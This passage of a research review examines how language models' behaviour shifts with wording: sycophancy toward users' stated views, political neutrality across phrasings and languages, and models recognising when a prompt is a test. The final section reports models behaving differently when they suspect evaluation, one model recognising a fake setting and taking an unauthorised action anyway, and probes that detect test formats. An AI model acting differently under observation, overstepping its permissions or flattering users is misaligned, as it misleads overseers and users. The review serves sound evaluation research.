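Huang and colleagues measured both average sycophancy and SPSS, the pairwise score described earlier, in nine open models. Llama 3.1 8B sided with the user in 67% of neutral requests for advice, but its SPSS was only 0.124. On unsupported statements, such as a guess about a partner's motives, Llama 3.2 3B agreed with 50% of the neutral versions and had an SPSS of 0.234. The figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the two models, but they do show that a model can be sycophantic often and still have a low SPSS. Making Llama 3.1 8B more consistent could therefore leave most of its sycophancy in place.

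Huang and colleagues also checked whether the effects of particular cues persisted after rewording, by testing two paraphrases of each cue on some of the unsupported statements and on Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. The table shows the change in sycophancy rate from the neutral prompt, in percentage points.

| Cue | Statements: original | Statements: paraphrases | Reddit posts: original | Reddit posts: paraphrases |
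|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Expressing distress | −0.8 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Asking for independent judgement | −19.6 | −18.2 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

The request for reassurance had a large and stable effect, whereas distress had little effect on the statements and a modest one on the posts. This is encouraging for the principle that a model should adapt its tone while keeping its verdict. Models can evidently respond to a distressed user without always changing sides, though this is harder for them when the user asks for a particular verdict. The judge model's instructions apply the same principle to open-ended advice, so an empathetic reply counts as sycophantic only if it also endorses the user's view. This distinction is not always easy to make, as many of the judge's disagreements with human annotators involved replies that mixed sympathy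 with partial endorsement.

A model that agrees with a user isn't necessarily being sycophantic, since it may give the same opinion whatever the user thinks. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for this by presenting opposite opinions in separate conversations. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time when the user preferred books to films but usually disagreed when the user preferred films, which suggests that its answers favoured books regardless of the user's view. On seven of 25 topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, it agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, and its average agreement was 93%. On well-established facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed with the false side less than 6% of the time.

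How often the model agreed with both sides depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. Buchan had asked the model to act as a friend in casual conversation and give its genuine opinion. Agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5% with a neutral prompt, and to 2% with a prompt that described the model as an expert. With these prompts the model declined to endorse either side, so a test that used only the neutral prompt would have missed the problem.

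Buchan also tried to reduce sycophancy by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, calculated from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing replies. This cut agreement on the seven topics by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements by 14%, from a similar starting level. Testing only false or disputed opinions would have missed this side effect.

### Questions with a known answer

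When a question has one correct answer, researchers can check whether agreeing with the user makes the model more or less accurate. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions. Each question appeared with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one, and the opinions came in 21 framings.

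All 14 models were most accurate when the user's opinion was correct and least accurate when it was wrong. On average across topics, models abandoned 19.5% of their initially correct answers when the user's opinion was wrong, and fixed 52.8% of their initially wrong answers when it was correct. A test that counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy would count these corrections as faults too. Larger models abandoned fewer correct answers, but they were no better at finding the right answer when their own was wrong and the user suggested a different wrong one.

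The user's expressed confidence was among the strongest influences, and "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive framing for both correct and incorrect opinions. Claimed expertise, authority over the model and social pressure had little effect, with accuracy varying by at most 2 percentage points between framings of each kind. Wang and colleagues also found that claimed expertise had little effect.

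The strongest framing, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", reduced accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. But the user has just said what "we" think, so X is arguably the correct reply to the literal question. When the user kept "We think" but asked "What do you think the answer is?", accuracy fell by no more than 16 points. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that asking what "we" think may have changed the task. Some of the opinions they counted as wrong are also debatable. One of the questions most likely to produce a change of answer asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, and "snake", "reptile" and "viper" are all correct.

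In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) separate asserting an answer from asking the model to check it, two cues that many tests combine. They gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba. When a model answered correctly, they followed up in English with a wrong option, presented either as a candidate or as the correct answer. Half of the follow-ups also asked the model to work out the answer independently. The table shows how often the models then chose the wrong option.

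| How the follow-up described the option | No request to check | Request to check |
|---|---|---|
| As a candidate | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| As the correct answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Asking the model to check halved how often it accepted an answer the user had suggested as a possibility, but had little effect when the user asserted that the answer was correct. The effect of asserting an answer rather than suggesting it therefore rose from about 20 points to 40. A researcher who compared "X is correct" with "X is a possibility, please check" would mix the effect of the assertion with that of the request to check, and couldn't treat the request as a neutral addition.

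The size of the effect depended on the exact words. Averaged over prompts with and without the request to check, changing "Candidate answer" to "Correct answer" added 42.5 points, and changing "Consider X as the candidate answer" to "Treat X as the correct answer" added 20.1. When Awuni and colleagues used follow-ups in the African languages themselves, one paraphrase in Twi reduced the rate at which Qwen3 8B switched to the wrong option from 70.8% (34 of 48 cases) to 4.2% (2 of 48). This result comes from one model and a small sample, but it shows how much a test in one language can depend on a single translation.

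The models may also have guessed many of their first answers. Only 34% (1,415 of 4,200) were correct, and random guessing among four options would give 25%. Accepting a user's correction would be reasonable after a guess. To test whether guessing explained the effect, Awuni and colleagues reordered the options and kept the 611 cases in which the model was right again. Asserting the wrong answer still added 34.8 points in those cases, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

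### Whether a user's confidence is evidence

Much of this behaviour is arguably reasonable. People who sound sure are right more often than people who sound doubtful, at least on many subjects, so a model that ignored confidence would discard useful information. Bhalla and Gligorić reject this argument for their own prompts because a nudge adds "no evidence, no argument, and no new facts". That is a little too strong. A user's confidence can be weak evidence, just as Shapira and colleagues argue that a user's stated belief can be, though what it is evidence of depends on the question.

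In matters of taste, a user's confidence mostly shows what the user likes. That matters when choosing a cat's name, so a model could reasonably approve of Luna for one user and Willow for another. The 24-point rise in agreement with a stated preference may therefore be partly justified. But by the same reasoning, "right?" should produce more agreement than "maybe?", since it signals a firmer preference, and nearly all of Parikh's models agreed more with "maybe?". This reasoning also doesn't justify agreement on Buchan's prompts about cats and dogs, which asked for the model's genuine opinion, because the user's preference is not evidence of that opinion.

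For factual questions, Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a user's opinion should count. The probability of each answer a, after the user names u, should be proportional to

Pr(a) × Pr(user names u | a).

Suppose a question has four options, and users who say they are sure are right 80% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other options. A model that starts 95% confident in its own answer, with the rest divided equally, should still be about 80% confident after such a user names a different one. A model that starts at 40%, with 20% for each alternative, should switch to the user's option, which now has a probability of 75%. Deferring to a confident user is therefore sensible on hard questions but usually wrong on easy ones.

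Seo and colleagues' models partly followed this pattern. In geography, wrong opinions made them give up 43% of their correct answers to the hardest questions and 11% to the easiest. Even the lower figure seems too high for questions that three reference models had all answered correctly, although some of the disputed opinions may inflate it. If the models were weighing evidence, it is also hard to explain why they responded to a user's confidence but barely to a claim of expertise, which should be at least as good evidence of whether the user is right.

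The clearest test compares prompts that express the same confidence in different grammar. "Consider that it's certainly A" gives no better reason to choose A than "Isn't it certainly A?" Yet when Llama 4 Scout compared two answers, it chose A about 68 times as often when a highly certain imperative nudged it towards A as when one nudged it away from A. For highly certain interrogatives, the ratio was 1.05. The interrogative may express slightly more doubt, but not nearly enough to justify that difference.

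## Political neutrality across phrasings and languages

A model may favour one political side because the user has stated a view, but it can also do so without such a cue. Two kinds of comparison can expose this second bias. An invariance test rewords a request and checks that the model treats it the same way. An equivariance test changes a request to argue for a policy into a request to argue against it, and checks that the model switches sides while showing the same care and willingness.

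Let m be the change that turns a request into its mirror image. Let s(y) be +1 or −1 according to the side that response y argues for, and let q(y) be how well it argues. Matching treatment requires

s(f(m(x))) = −s(f(x)) and q(f(m(x))) = q(f(x)).

A model can meet either requirement and fail the other. eWeek's *Anthropic*, an article on one developer's test, gives an example of a mirrored pair of requests. One is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other is to argue that it weakens healthcare. Suppose two models each write both essays, with the requests worded in two ways, and a reader marks each essay out of 10.

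| Request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Argue that the Act strengthens healthcare" | 9 | 9 |
| "Argue that the Act weakens healthcare" | 4 | 9 |
| "Make the case that the Act strengthens healthcare" | 9 | 4 |
| "Make the case that the Act weakens healthcare" | 4 | 4 |

Model A responds the same way to either wording but always writes better essays for the Act's supporters. Model B treats the two sides alike under each wording but writes worse essays for anyone who says "make the case". Model B could still treat the sides unequally in practice, because political opponents often choose different words. If the Act's critics mostly wrote "make the case" and its supporters mostly wrote "argue", Model B would write worse essays for the critics despite passing every mirrored test.

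### Why questionnaire scores are unstable

Most research has measured which side a model takes when asked for its view, often with the Political Compass Test. This online questionnaire has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from socially libertarian to authoritarian.

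*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2024, is an influential critique of this approach. As Haller and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that real users are unlikely to ask chatbots survey questions, and that models can give very different answers when they don't have to choose from fixed options. A questionnaire score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model discusses politics with its users.

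Haller and colleagues tried to make such scores more stable. They took seven questions about values from a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and generated 50 paraphrases of each. One was the statement about state security measures, on which Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer from "no" to "yes". They measured bias as the model's probability of answering "yes" minus the share of elected Swiss politicians who answered "yes". The larger Llama model's bias did not vary less across paraphrases. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 30 points for the 405-billion-parameter version.

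The variation fell to 16 points for the smaller Llama and 12 for the larger one when the prompt first showed a politician's answers to 60 other questions. Random answers reduced the smaller model's variation almost as much, which suggests that it mainly used the examples to learn what kind of answer to give. The method also changes what the test measures, since the model now predicts a politician's next answer. A stable score may have no political meaning. The lowest variation, 1.9 points, came from a version of OLMo 7B that answered "no" to every question.

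In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, sampling 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other prompt features for each test condition. The larger models leaned towards the libertarian left on average. Changing the language often moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two models whose scores are half a point apart. Asking a model to play a political role had a much larger effect. Gemma 3 12B's economic score moved from −2.73 to +6.94 with a free-market persona and to −7.42 with a Marxist one.

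Some of the instability comes from the questionnaire's scoring. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. With the options in their usual order, a model that always picked the first one would score about 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, regardless of the statements' content.

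To remove such effects, Debevc and colleagues averaged over reversed orders and labels, so that a model choosing by position would score zero. But a score near zero can also come from moderate views, random answers or strong answers that cancel out. To tell these apart, they measured the share of individual answers that pointed in the libertarian-left direction, which would be 50% by chance. Gemma 3 1B scored 50% on both axes, so its central score is not evidence of moderate views. Gemma 3 27B scored about 70% on both.

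When told to be centrist, the 27B model chose "strongly" options for 21% of economic statements, down from 61%. The share of its economic answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. Its answers became milder but not much more balanced, and users might notice the change in tone more than the remaining lean.

Some of these changes did more than reword the prompt. One preamble told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale, and agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.20 steps. The similar rise for astrology suggests that the models were following the instruction rather than moving politically to the right. When Qwen models could reason before answering, their scores varied less across prompts, but their average economic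 position also moved 0.33 points to the left.

### Playing opposite sides

A persona is part of the context, not the wording, so a model playing a socialist should answer differently from one playing a conservative. Role-play can still test neutrality by showing whether a model plays opposing sides equally well. In Debevc and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 27B answered in the assigned direction as follows.

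| Persona | Economic statements | Social statements |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% |
| Authoritarian right | 77% | 81% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 53% |

The model played the libertarian left somewhat more faithfully than the authoritarian right. When it played the authoritarian left, its answers to social questions were close to chance. A search for typical refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of the models' explanations of their social answers in that role, so refusals don't explain this. In one reply, the model rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. That is a reasonable reading of the role, so the questionnaire's definition of an authoritarian leftist may be partly at fault.

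Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, found an apparently opposite asymmetry. They gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas with features such as jobs and interests, then added political labels. Right-authoritarian labels moved every model in the intended direction, but left-libertarian labels moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economics. The two results are compatible, because a model that already leans to the libertarian left has less room to move further that way. A fair comparison should therefore measure both how well the model plays each side and how far it moves from its usual position.

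The models' answers spread widely over the political compass even when their personas have no political labels, and the spread is wider in larger models. This is acceptable when the user has asked the model to play a role, but it would be harder to justify if the political answers changed merely because a user mentioned being a farmer.

### Votes on parliamentary motions

Real political decisions provide far more test material than a questionnaire. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, and compared the models' votes with the parties' votes. They used only the part of each motion that proposes action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and several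 small open models, agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right parties.

For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, Chen and colleagues also reworded the voting instruction. They added detail, reversed the order of the options, or replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose". Small models such as Mistral 7B changed a noticeable share of their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely changed theirs. The small models had also tended to assign the two options more similar probabilities, so a slight change in wording could more easily change a vote. But the models' overall political positions hardly changed.

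Those two findings fit together because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose rewording flips a share F of a model's votes, independently and equally often in each direction. Over n motions, the share of votes "for" will then typically change by about

√(F/n).

If 20% of votes flip, the average typically changes by 0.9 percentage points over 2,701 motions, 5.7 points over the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, and 17 points over Haller and colleagues' seven questions. A large set of items can therefore give a stable average even when individual answers are unreliable. The average is useful for describing the model, but a user who asks about one motion gets only one of those answers. Adding items also doesn't help if a wording pushes every vote in the same direction.

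Chen and colleagues did not reword the motions themselves, so their check doesn't show whether a differently worded proposal would get the same vote. It also doesn't rule out a general tendency to vote "for", which would increase a model's agreement with parties that support most motions. Reversing each motion would test for this. If a model supported both a proposal to raise a tax and a proposal not to raise it, its votes would reflect that tendency rather than a political position.

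A separate experiment kept each motion fixed and changed only the party named as its author. The effect of naming party p is the average change in support:

effect of p = (1/n) Σ [R(p, i) − R(none, i)] × 100%,

where R is 1 if the model votes for motion i and 0 if it votes against. Across all three countries, GPT-4o mini supported motions less when the prompt attributed them to right-wing parties. Llama 2 7B often became more supportive whichever party the prompt named. Knowing who proposed a vague motion could reasonably affect how someone expects it to work out. But that reason applies to parties on both sides, so it doesn't easily justify a penalty that falls mainly on one.

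### The same question in different languages

Studies disagree about how much a model's position changes with language. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used the Political Compass statements and found different average scores in different languages. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave four models a neutral description of a historical event and the views of two countries involved in it. The models chose which view was correct, or said that both or neither were. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models on ten values, such as benevolence and power, by having each rate how well 40 short portraits of people's values described the model.

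| Study | Languages | Translation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadeem and colleagues | 32 | By people, with cultural adaptation | Mean scores from −2.49 (Portuguese) to +2.62 (Zulu) |
| Salnikov and colleagues | English, Chinese, Russian, French | Google Translate | "Only marginal differences" |
| Huang, Qin and colleagues | English, Chinese | Validated Chinese version | Correlations of 0.954 to 0.991 between languages |

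Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. A correlation compares the pattern of scores and ignores any shift that affects them all equally. If a model scored one point further right on every item in Chinese than in English, the correlation would still be 1. The value profiles were also similar even between different models. In English, nearly all pairs of models had correlations above 0.85, since most models put benevolence well above power. Agreement between two languages on such general values is weak evidence of agreement on taxes or immigration. It may not even predict choices about values, because the models' questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.32 with their choices in everyday dilemmas.

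Salnikov and colleagues' results also contain larger differences than their summary suggests. The table shows how often each model chose the American view of 14 events involving the United States and China.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| Average | 51.8% | 50.0% |

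The average barely changes because two models moved away from the American view and two moved towards it. Qwen, a Chinese model, chose the American view more often in Chinese than in English, so the models don't consistently favour the country whose language the prompt uses. But each change involves only two or three of the 14 events, and some could be due to chance.

Nadeem and colleagues' figures, which appear to come from a DeepSeek model, are similarly imprecise. They estimated 95% intervals from the 62 statements, and 18 of the 32 intervals include zero, among them those for French, German and Chinese, so the data don't show a clear leaning in those languages. Portuguese and Zulu clearly differ from each other, because their intervals are far apart. English and Chinese, at −1.10 and −0.55, could easily be the same, as each estimate is uncertain by about a point. Comparing the answers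 statement by statement would test for differences between languages more precisely than comparing two averages.

Thai and five African languages (Amharic, Northern Sotho, Tsonga, Xhosa and Zulu) had scores clearly above zero, which the researchers interpret as right-wing or authoritarian. But the model may understand some of these languages less well. The score is based on how strongly a reply agrees or disagrees with a statement, so a tendency to agree with poorly understood statements could look like a political leaning. Presenting each statement together with its opposite in the same language would help distinguish this tendency from an actual leaning.

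Translation could also explain some of the differences. Cultural adaptation may make a statement sound more natural but change what it claims, and machine translation may lose a political connotation. Even a careful translation provides only one wording of each item, and Haller and colleagues found that rewording an item within a single language can reverse a model's answer.

Much of the apparent conflict seems to come from differences in measurement, and some of the largest shifts may come from a model's weakness in particular languages. Testing this would require running the same models on the same items, with several independent translations of each item. The existing evidence doesn't support a general claim that models adopt the politics of whatever language they are using. Debevc and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that changing the language moved the scores but usually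 left the political personas in the same order.

### Developers' own tests

In November 2025, Anthropic published an automated version of its "Paired Prompts" test, which sends a model requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the replies. The test uses thousands of prompts and, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), scores how well the model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. Counting refusals is necessary because a model that turned down both requests would treat the two sides equally without helping either. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed or matched competing models in Anthropic's results.

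Claude models did the grading, so Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Such a pair fails the definition above because only one side got its argument. A score for even-handedness can therefore depend on what the grader counts as matching treatment.

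Opposite political biases can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model writes better left-wing essays on healthcare and, by the same margin, better right-wing essays on gun control. The average of left-wing quality minus right-wing quality will be zero, while the average of the absolute gaps will include both differences. But the absolute gap also counts random variation between essays, as SPSS does for sycophancy. A sound test would report both averages and sample several replies to each request.

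OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses a different design. It gives the model realistic, open-ended prompts, worded in ways that range from neutral to politically charged, and scores the replies on several kinds of bias. It covers only ChatGPT's text replies and excludes web search behaviour. Varying how charged the prompts are tests whether loaded language makes replies less balanced, so the design is closer to an invariance test than to a mirrored comparison. The replies can't always be identical, because a charged question may contain a false premise that the reply has to address. Axios reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any previous OpenAI model. Both companies have since released newer models, so these results don't describe the current ones.

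Neither test settles what neutrality is, and Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Matching treatment is a reasonable standard when the dispute is mainly about values, or when both sides have serious evidence. It works less well when the facts favour one side. If one user asks for an essay arguing that an election result was accurate and another asks for one arguing that it was fraudulent, the model could put equal effort into both, but making them equally persuasive might require it to invent evidence for one. The model should then be equally willing to help and equally strict about accuracy, even if one essay ends up weaker.

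Official demands for neutrality face the same difficulty. Fortune linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI". Bernardelle and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House stated that AI systems "must be free from ..." and should pursue objective truth. These aims can conflict if people treat an accurate but politically unwelcome answer as biased. It would help to test them separately, using mirrored requests to measure fairness between the sides and questions with known answers to measure accuracy.

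Telling a model to be neutral may not achieve much. When Salnikov and colleagues added an instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes, GPT-4o mini's preference for the American view over the Chinese one hardly changed, from 81% to 83% over repeated runs.

### Disputed territories and national laws

Political questions about territory and law make it harder to say what should stay the same across languages. For example, Britain governs the Falkland Islands, which Argentina claims as the Malvinas. One user might ask in English who owns the islands, and another might ask in Spanish. Salnikov and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that examined whether models answer such questions consistently across languages.

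The best argument for letting answers differ between languages is that language helps to show what a user needs. A Spanish speaker asking about the Falkland Islands is more likely to be reading an Argentine textbook or to want Argentina's legal argument explained, and will probably expect the name "Malvinas". Making answers uniform also requires choosing a standard, which may favour one language or culture. Huang, Qin and colleagues worry that current training gives models a homogenised moral profile that is insensitive to culture. Nadeem and colleagues, who favour uniformity, adjusted a model's activations to bring its political scores in different languages closer together, which reduced the gap between the highest and lowest from 5.1 points to 1.7. But their method aligns every language with English, and they acknowledge that this may leave an English-centred bias.

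A model that told English speakers the Falkland Islands (Malvinas) are British and Spanish speakers that they are Argentine would give each group the answer it was presumed to want. This would resemble sycophancy, except that the model would be inferring the user's opinion from their language. The inference would often be wrong, since most Spanish speakers are not Argentine. Such answers could also make disputes worse, because each side would find its claim confirmed by a seemingly impartial source and would have no reason to suspect that the other side had read something different.

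The second argument seems stronger for the substance of the answer. The facts about which government controls the islands, which one claims them and on what grounds are the same in every language. A reply can use the local name and first explain the claim that the reader is likely to be studying, but it should not omit the other claim or change the assessment of either. Some governments require maps to show their preferred borders, and a developer may have to comply in those countries. That would be a reason to vary the answer by the user's location, which language doesn't reliably indicate.

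The correct answer to a question about national law differs between countries, so the user's language can help to choose which country's law to start with, as in the Portuguese question about a landlord's notice. The country matters much less if a user asks in German whether a law on assisted dying is just, and the reply should give the main arguments the same weight as in any other language. The hardest cases combine law with territory, as when two states both claim the right to tax the same land. A resident then needs to know what each state's law says and which state actually enforces its rules there, and neither depends on the language of the question.

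## Behaviour when a prompt looks like a test

The wording of a prompt can also suggest why someone wrote it. A neat multiple-choice question, a company with an invented name or a note about scoring makes it likely that a researcher is testing the model. Under the criterion set out earlier, a model may show evaluation awareness, for example by saying that a prompt looks like a test, but not evaluation gaming. It should follow the same instructions and limits as in ordinary use.

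### Recognition and conduct

Let h be the share of tests that a model takes for tests, and f the share of ordinary prompts that it mistakes for tests. Suppose it behaves well with probability g when it believes it is in a test, and with probability b when it doesn't. It then behaves well in hg + (1 − h)b of tests and in fg + (1 − f)b of ordinary conversations. The difference is

gap = (h − f)(g − b).

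The term h − f measures recognition, and g − b measures how much behaviour depends on it. A model that recognises 90% of tests and suspects 30% of ordinary prompts of being tests has h − f = 0.6. If it is honest in 98% of replies when it suspects a test and in 80% otherwise, tests will overstate its honesty by 0.6 × 0.18, or about 11 percentage points. If it is equally honest either way, the gap is zero, even if it recognises every test. The formula assumes that tests and ordinary prompts are otherwise alike.

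Developers could try to shrink either term, but conduct is the better target. A model recognises tests using the same knowledge of how people write that helps it spot scam emails, so removing that knowledge would probably do damage elsewhere. More realistic tests can lower h, but it is hard to know by how much. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had people rate 100 of their 904 test scenarios for naturalness, and the average was 3.91 out of 5. But a model may notice signs of a test that people miss.

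### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The dataset had 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The best of nine models had an AUC of 0.83. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the figure for people as about 0.92.

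Li and colleagues built a newer set of 746 transcripts and tested 12 models on it. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The transcripts and questions differ from Needham and colleagues', so these scores don't show how close models are to human performance.

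Some of this apparent recognition depends on surface form. Every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as closer to real use than conversations written by other models. The identity of the writer explained 11.25% of the variance in scores for real conversations, although it should have explained none. The wording of the question mattered too. When asked about the likely motive behind transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never said it was to measure performance, but it called more than 89% of the same transcripts tests when asked about their origin.

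Asking a model whether something is a test gives a rough upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, and what it mentions spontaneously gives a lower limit, which can be very low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to MASK's honesty prompts. The linear probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the reply would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and a random direction in the activations did about as well. Silence is therefore poor evidence that a model has not recognised a test. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did, but that further analysis suggested it could often tell them from real use without saying so.

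### What developers report about conduct

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes how the company tested the model. It reports that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. According to the card, this has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes individual conversations that Anthropic examined with a tool that turns a model's activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic had another Claude model look for descriptions that went beyond what Mythos had written. In some conversations, Mythos apparently recognised a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. It also behaved well in a long simulated exchange with a user who had become heavily dependent on it, declining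 to make major life decisions for the user and directing them to a therapist and to people in their life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but one of the tool's descriptions was "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Mythos briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test of its consistency, but only much later. In other conversations, Mythos apparently recognised that the setting was fake and that the test offered it a chance to take an unauthorised action, and took it anyway.

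These cases show that recognising a test doesn't always lead to good behaviour. They don't show how common each pattern is, because Anthropic chose conversations that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. The tool's descriptions may also be inaccurate. The good conduct in the emotional support conversation doesn't show that g equals b, because there was no matching conversation in which Mythos believed the user was real.

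A separate set of tests measured how models behaved when they had concluded that their setting was not real. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 were significantly less likely than the earlier Mythos 5 to take seriously harmful actions in that situation. Reducing such actions matters in practice because a model can mistake a real setting for an unreal one.

Researchers can compare g and b by changing, or "steering", a model's activations. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests, and in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Recognising a test therefore probably improved that 2025 model's conduct. But steering can have side effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that strong steering made one Qwen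 model return empty replies.

Some evaluators discard results when a model recognises the test. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model had shown "many clear examples" of saying that they looked like tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment for a similar reason. Discarding results is prudent when nobody has measured g − b. But the same paper cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. If so, a high rate of recognition is weak evidence of gaming.

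### Whether probes detect tests or formats

Much of the evidence that models internally represent whether a prompt is a test comes from linear probes trained on benchmark questions and real users' messages. The two kinds of prompt differ in format as well as purpose, since benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates. Devbunova separated purpose from format by building four sets of prompts, one for each combination.

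The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and a set of school mathematics problems. The ordinary messages were the first messages of chatbot conversations collected in ShareGPT. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable messages as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, without mentioning a test. For tests in a conversational format, Devbunova used the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. The main comparison used 1,076 benchmark questions and as many ordinary messages, matched for length.

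Devbunova then recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of each prompt and trained two kinds of probe. The usual probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary messages. The paired probe was trained on 80% of the prompts in all four sets and tested on the rest. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as tests, using activations from layer 24.

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual probe | Paired probe |
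|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Openings of MuTual dialogues | Test | Conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | Ordinary use | Conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages, reformatted | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe evidently tracked format, and the results were similar at other layers. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' messages in an academic tone but without a template, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. Answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in affected the results more than tone did. Before Devbunova removed them, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

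The 94.5% may not all be mistakes. People rarely send a chatbot a question with four lettered options, so that format is good evidence of a test, wherever the question came from. The 0% for the MuTual dialogues suggests that the probe would miss tests written as ordinary conversation, but a single opening turn, without the rest of its task, gives little sign of being a test.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned to separate purpose from format. It may instead have learned to identify the datasets, since its test prompts came from the same four datasets as its training prompts. Each dataset had features unrelated to its purpose. For example, the MuTual openings were shorter than the other prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 had written all the reformatted messages. The paired probe also classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. This may be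 because those prompts closely resemble real requests, but the result gives little reason to think that the probe had learned a general concept of a test. Training the probe on three of the datasets and testing it on the fourth would be more informative.

The experiment used one fairly small model and only linear probes, so it can't rule out other internal signals of a test. It also didn't measure behaviour, and the model may never use the features a probe relies on. Llama might have answered the reformatted messages as it answered the originals, or changed its answers because of signs neither probe detected. As with the honesty probes discussed earlier, a probe's high score on familiar prompts shows little about what a model will do.

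### What a direct test requires

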